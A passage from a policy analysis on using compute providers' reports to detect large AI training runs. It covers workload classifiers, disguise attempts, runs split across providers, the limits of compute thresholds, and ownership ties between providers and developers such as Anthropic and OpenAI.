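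The check's weakness is the reference recording, which the verifier makes on the operator's own chips. A tax authority would be in a somewhat similar position if it had to learn what an honest return looks like from the taxpayer's own accounts. When Kimpson left declared idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on during almost all idle time, so the verifier would at least have noticed the mistake. A corrupted recording was worse, because the check could then miss hidden training without raising an alarm. The verifier can test the check on known training work, but this exposes only some of the failures.

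The largest of these experiments used eight chips, whereas a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs tens of thousands. Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate a data centre because companies keep facility-scale measurements confidential. Larger runs may well be easier to recognise, since Rahman and Tajdari found that communication between chips gave the classifier more information. Compute providers already hold the data that would show whether they are.

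### Customers who disguise their work

A customer that wants to avoid a report may disguise training as another kind of workload. All four tests included attempts to do this. Rahman and Tajdari detected training 43 to 87 percent of the time against the hardest disguises that their classifier had not seen before. Gargiulo and Kulp detected it at least 99 percent of the time for three of their four disguises and 48 to 88 percent of the time for the fourth. Adding another rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

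Disguising the type of work also slows training, by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's test. The most effective disguise in the simulated data centre let 13 percent of runs escape detection for a full day, but in small experiments it needed 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model. At that rate, a run that would have cost $50 million would cost about $97 million. The extra chip-hours would appear on the bill, so hiding the type of work makes the amount of compute used easier to notice.

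These results cover only the disguises researchers thought of, and a developer with more money and more at stake could look for others. The classifiers improved quickly when they had examples of a new disguise, which suggests a regulator would have to keep funding this research instead of buying a detector once.

### What counts as part of the run

Even a correct classifier can detect only that chips are training, not whether they are training one large model or running many experiments. It therefore can't expose a developer that relabels part of a large run as experiments. Network readings would help. If 30,000 chips constantly exchange data, they are probably working on the same model, since separate experiments have little reason to communicate.

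Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary between training and inference. A model attempts many problems, and the developer then adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are inference and the adjustments are training, but both are part of producing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that as training and inference become more alike, the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

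The law can also count as training compute what a classifier correctly labels as inference. PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines count the generation of synthetic training data towards a model's training compute, along with later fine-tuning. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and 0.3 × 10^25 to generate the training text with another model. The legal total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. A provider that classified both jobs correctly would report 0.8 × 10^25 of training and 0.3 × 10^25 of inference, and would have no way of knowing that both counted towards the same model.

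A regulator could avoid this by asking providers to interpret less. The provider would report total compute, with a rough division by type of work, and the developer would explain how the parts fit together. The explanation would still be a self-report, but it would have to account for all the compute the provider had measured.

### Runs divided among providers

Everything so far assumes that the run takes place at one provider. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, reinforcement learning needs less communication between distant machines than other training does, so as its use grows, it may become more practical to divide a run among several providers to stay below the reporting threshold.

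Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information with each other. A regulator could instead combine the providers' reports itself, much as the IRS adds up a taxpayer's forms from several banks, so that competitors wouldn't have to share customer lists. But the IRS can add up the forms only because they all carry the same taxpayer number. Compute reports would need a common identifier for each customer and its owners, the same reporting period and the same method of calculation.

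Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also record how fast each customer computes, to catch customers whose total computation at any one provider stays below the threshold. A customer using 30,000 chips at 40 percent utilization performs only about 3 × 10^25 operations in a month, but a rule based on speed would bring that customer to the regulator's attention even if it left after that month.

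Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist (2025) that regulators could detect divided runs if each host can tell what kind of work its chips are running. Pooling depends on this classification, because without it the regulator would mostly find large companies that use several providers to serve their customers.

### Does training compute track what matters?

If a bank correctly reports a customer's interest, the tax authority has the number it needs, because income is what the government taxes. Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the harm it might cause, so even a perfect measurement of compute can mislead.

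Better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold less effective over time, but nobody knows quite how fast. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a model that now needs 10^26 FLOP, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months, would need only about 3,300 chips for the same period after two years. At the fast end, it would need 500 chips after one year, which would put it well below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

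A regulator can lower the threshold in response, but it then has to watch many more customers. *The Closing Window* concludes that regulation through compute would probably become infeasible if a dangerous model ever needed only a single consumer chip.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it compute for longer on each question. In an illustrative example from *Beyond Training* (2026), one design needs 10^26 FLOP of training to reach a capability, while another needs only 10^24 because it makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that many such techniques stop helping beyond some point. He suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 for ordinary models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models adapted to benefit from long computation. A provider could measure both amounts, but it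 would have to take the developer's word on whether the lower threshold applied.

A provider could also report inference compute, since it bills customers for that too. But high inference use may only mean that a model is popular, because a shopping assistant with 100 million users can use more compute than a dangerous model with ten users.

A small model can also gain abilities from a large one through distillation, in which it learns from the large model's answers. The small model's training run can be far below the threshold even though the large model's may have been well above it.

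Leading developers' newer models don't always take more training compute than their older ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI has published neither figure, so this is weaker evidence than a measured comparison. If the estimate is right, a regulator that ranked the two models by training compute would have paid more attention to the older one.

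Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that better data and designs can raise capability without more compute, and recommends compute as an initial measure for finding models that need closer evaluation. *Beyond Training*, despite its criticism, also considers thresholds a useful first screen. Regulators can apply a threshold before a model exists, when few other measurements are available.

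This seems largely right. New capabilities have tended to appear first in the models that used the most compute, so a high threshold should catch many of them early, even if it misses later imitations that use less compute. In tax terms, the compute figure would help choose whom to audit but would not determine how much anyone owes. A rough measure works tolerably well for this because the audit can correct a false alarm.

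Nobody examines a model that stays below the threshold, so if a dangerous model falls below it, the mistake goes uncorrected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes 10^24 FLOP as the most cautious of the thresholds it considers, but says it may burden developers unnecessarily. About 300 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three months, so providers would have to report many customers whose models raise no concern.

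## Ownership data: how often the compute provider is a separate company

A compute provider's measurements are a third-party report only if the provider isn't also the developer. Of five leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from other companies. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) mostly use machines that their parent companies own. Even the rented machines often belong to a company that holds shares in the developer.

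### Whose machines the developers use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each developer used at the end of 2025. The figures cover computing used for research and for serving users as well as for training, because developers rarely disclose where a particular training run takes place.

| Developer | Estimated capacity in H100 equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Whose machines | Nearest tax counterpart |
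|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Rented; in 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Family firm or ordinary employee, depending on the provider |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google's | Self-employed |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Rented from Amazon and Google; SpaceX and CoreWeave added in 2026 | Mostly family firm |
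| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta's, with roughly a tenth rented | Self-employed |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79 million) | SpaceX's, with up to a tenth elsewhere | Self-employed |

By the middle estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about 48 percent of the five developers' capacity, so the owner and the developer were separate companies for roughly half of it. Providers that held no shares in their customer supplied far less. Anthropic rented mainly from two of its shareholders, and OpenAI rented partly from Microsoft, one of OpenAI's shareholders. Even if we count all of OpenAI's capacity as independent and add what Meta and SpaceXAI may have rented, the independent share is only about 31 percent.

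These arrangements can change within months. In 2024, xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s at Oracle. By that September, it had 100,000 chips running in its own data centre, Colossus 1, near Memphis. A reporting duty on outside providers would have covered Grok 2 but not the models xAI trained at Colossus. In May 2026, SpaceX, which had bought xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2 to Anthropic. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October.

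Regulators need to know where large runs take place, and a developer needs only a small part of its capacity for one. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs less than 2 percent of the capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If OpenAI bought that much hardware and kept renting the rest, it could do such a run without any third-party report. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, both OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in 2026.

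### The self-employed, the family firm and the ordinary employee

Google, Meta and SpaceX are like the nurse with the tutoring income, because no outsider has a record of what they do on their own machines. They keep their own records. Google, for example, has to divide its chips between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers, and its finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025. But some of DeepMind's work also runs inside the cloud business, and Epoch AI could only estimate DeepMind's share of the total at between 32 and 67 percent.

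An internal record also lacks the check that a bill provides, because DeepMind can use Google's chips without money leaving the company. Teams competing for the same chips presumably watch each other's allocations, but they all work for the same employer.

A father who employs his son may gain from a false wage report, since the tax saved stays in the family. The counterpart in AI is a developer that rents compute from one of its shareholders. After Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, Amazon owns 14.7 percent of the company and Google owns 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

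The developer most like an ordinary employee is one that rents compute from a company with no stake in the developer, as OpenAI does from Oracle. The provider can also be a smaller company. Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, about a quarter of the power that all of OpenAI's computing drew at the end of 2025. The comparison to employment is loose, though, because the developer pays the provider, while an employer pays its employee.

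The table below shows the main ties. The figures for Anthropic's minimum spending come from its share prospectus, as described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its figures come from *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German investment site. The article divides the largest possible value of each contract by the provider's total signed but unfulfilled orders, so its percentages are rough upper limits.

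| Provider and developer | Provider's stake in the developer | Contract | Share of provider's backlog (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7% (November 2026) | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | No estimate |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.7% (November 2026) | At least $114.5 billion, to 2033 | No estimate |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | None reported | $1.25 billion a month, to May 2029 | No estimate |
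| Microsoft and OpenAI | Shareholder | $250 billion | Up to 37% |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion | $138 billion | Up to 24% |
| Oracle and OpenAI | None reported | About $300 billion | Up to 45% |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI | None reported | Up to $22 billion | Up to 17% |

A compute provider sometimes invests in a customer that is also paying it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) reports that Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI together with a $100 billion extension of OpenAI's cloud contract with Amazon. Amazon initially committed only $15 billion of the investment, and the rest depended on conditions.

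### What an accurate report could cost the provider

Most large training runs are legal, and the provider loses almost nothing by reporting one. A conflict arises if an accurate report would lead a regulator to delay a model or investigate its developer.

A provider with a stake could then lose current rentals, later orders and some of the stake's value. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services and keep a fee. Those sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

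Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are large enough to matter even to them. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) values the combined stakes at more than $300 billion at the offer price, with Amazon's worth about $159 billion. If an accurate report led to a delay that cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent, Amazon would lose about $8 billion on paper. If a false report had an even chance of staying secret, the penalty on detection would have to exceed $8 billion to make lying unprofitable. A fine of a few million dollars would make no difference, but one set as a percentage of worldwide turnover, like the fine the EU can impose on developers, might.

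However, Amazon and Google both sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Google owns 13.7 percent of Anthropic and all of DeepMind, so a delay to Anthropic's next model would cost it money as a shareholder but might help it as a competitor. Neither Google's nor Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry votes. Hiding a training run would require two rivals to agree on a false figure, which would be harder for them than for a father and son because each company would then hold damaging information about the other.

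Anthropic warns in its prospectus that relying on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The warning is about providers restricting Anthropic's access to compute, not about reporting, but it suggests that Anthropic doesn't count on its shareholders to act in its interest. A provider that competes with a developer might even overstate the developer's compute to cause it trouble, which is another reason to check the provider's report against the developer's own filing.

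A provider that owns no shares in a developer may still depend heavily on it. On 4 December 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running almost 20 percent below plan, Oracle's shares fell by 9.4 percent and CoreWeave's by 12.2 percent. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, fell by 3.7 percent. Other news may have moved the shares that day, but it makes sense that Oracle fell further than Microsoft. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres, and OpenAI may account for almost half its backlog, while Microsoft has many other sources of income. A regulator that judged independence by shareholdings alone would trust Oracle more than Microsoft, which may be a mistake.

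Smaller providers can depend extremely heavily on one customer. According to Epoch AI's reading of CoreWeave's accounts, one customer, very likely Microsoft, accounted for 72 percent of the company's revenue in 2025. The chip company Cerebras has a contract with OpenAI worth almost 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. OpenAI has also lent Cerebras $1 billion and holds warrants, which are rights to buy Cerebras shares. OpenAI could therefore end up owning part of the company that reports on it.

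Long contracts protect a provider against losing a customer over an honest report. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses the computing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from a small financial site, says that Anthropic can end these three contracts if the supplier fails to fix a material breach, and can drop parts of the Microsoft contract if the computing for them is delivered late or not at all. A report required by law presumably wouldn't count as a breach. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant could hire a more lenient auditor.

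The protection covers only existing orders. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031, and Google wants as much of that spending as it can get. SpaceX is less protected because its contract with Anthropic can end early, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic but have fairly secure revenue from it, while SpaceX has no reported stake and could lose $15 billion a year. Most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are not public.

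### Would anyone notice a false report?

A 100-day run on 30,000 H100s would cost a developer about $144 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the provider left that run out of its report, nobody could spot the omission by comparing the two companies' published totals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, so the missing run would be less than 2 percent of a half-year's spending. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Google's and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic, which are among the largest, appear in the suppliers' public filings only as part of bigger totals.

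The individual bills would reveal the run, but only to someone who compares them with the compute report. A financial auditor checks whether the provider has stated its revenue correctly and would have no reason to look at that report. The provider could therefore pass its audit and still send the regulator a false compute report. To use auditors, a government would have to extend their task to the compute report and make the provider's managers legally liable for it.

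Many people would know about the omission. The provider's engineers keep the cluster running and its accountants send the bills, while the developer's staff use the machines and approve the payments. As in the agency model, any of them could reveal it, which is probably the best reason to expect reasonably honest reports even from Amazon or Microsoft. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of large AI models, recommends stronger legal protection for whistleblowers in the industry.

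Subletting gives a regulator another check. Microsoft rents some of its computing from smaller providers, such as CoreWeave, and rents it out to its own customers. CoreWeave would report Microsoft as its customer, and Microsoft would report OpenAI. If CoreWeave reports 2 × 10^26 FLOP for Microsoft and Microsoft can account for only 1 × 10^26, the regulator knows to ask Microsoft about the rest. But a regulator that added up all the reports would count the sublet computing twice.

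The figures may also differ when both companies report honestly. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on perhaps up to a quarter as much capacity as OpenAI itself uses. If Microsoft includes this capacity in its report on OpenAI and OpenAI leaves it out of its filing, the two won't match, so the rule would have to define who counts as the user.

### Treating in-house computing as if the company had sold it

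Heim and colleagues want their proposed duties to cover compute providers that belong to a developer or have close links with one. They argue that a company shouldn't be able to escape these duties by labelling its computing as internal or by failing to name itself as a customer. Google's data-centre division would report DeepMind's use just as it would report Anthropic's, and DeepMind would file its own figure.

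In tax, this resembles a plumber who sets up a company and becomes its only employee. The company must file a wage statement, so the tax authority now gets two documents, but the plumber writes both. The duty to file closes the gap in coverage without making the reporter independent. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would still be self-reporters, although at companies that large, different staff would prepare the two filings from different records. In Norway, the signs of hidden wages were strongest at firms with few employees, which gives some reason to expect more accurate reporting from a company like Google than from a one-person firm.

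The reporting duty would have to cover every team in the company. Meta also trains large models to recommend posts and advertisements, using thousands of chips at a time. Epoch AI can only narrow the AI lab's share of Meta's compute to between a third and four-fifths. If Meta had to report only the lab's use, it could avoid reporting a large run by assigning it to the advertising team.

### Reports from the owners of clusters

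Under the cluster reports in the 2023 US order, owners including Google, Meta and xAI would have declared how much computing capacity they had, but capacity is a poor guide to training. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents left for its own lab after renting chips to Anthropic. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days. A report of that capacity shows that SpaceXAI could easily have carried out a large run, but not whether it did. Each of the five developers would still be the only source of information on its own runs.

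Outsiders can at least check capacity. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track large sites, such as Meta's Prometheus and the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Chip makers could also report their sales, which would give a regulator a third-party report on the hardware of Google, Meta and SpaceX. But chip makers have financial ties to AI companies. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC bought shares in Anthropic when it went public, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and Meta and Google are among the chip industry's biggest customers. Google also designs its own TPUs, which provide around three-quarters of its compute according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, so a reporting duty that covered only sellers of finished chips, such as Nvidia, would miss most of Google's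 hardware.

The rule should also apply to whoever operates a cluster, since the legal owner may know little about it. Outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centres and will own part of Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building.

### Sending in an auditor

An outside auditor could compare a company's filing with its usage logs and readings from its chips. This is the only remedy here that gives a regulator an independent check on in-house computing. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that the regulator would have to choose the auditor and control the auditor's pay.

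The auditor could still miss a run if the company withheld that run's logs, but capacity reports would help. If a company has declared a cluster of 100,000 chips and its logs cover only 70,000, the auditor can ask what the other 30,000 were doing.

*Certified Safe* goes further and proposes requiring a regulator's permission before a large training run begins, followed by monitoring during training. It lists unapproved use within the developer's own company as one of the main difficulties. It also calls for urgent research into tracking compute, since a developer that wants to avoid the process has to hide the run.

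| Remedy | OpenAI and Anthropic, on rented machines | Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, on their own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Providers report outside customers only | Third-party report, often from a shareholder | Self-reporters, with no second filing |
| The same duty covers in-house computing | Third-party report, often from a shareholder | Self-reporters, with two filings from one company |
| Cluster owners report capacity | Self-reporters on their runs | Self-reporters on their runs and their capacity |
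| An auditor chosen by the regulator checks the logs | Independent check, if the audit covers the provider | Independent check |

The number of companies to audit would be manageable at first. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. SpaceX would be an obvious sixth company to audit. Chinese companies own some of the rest, and a US or European regulator has no power to send auditors to their data centres in China.
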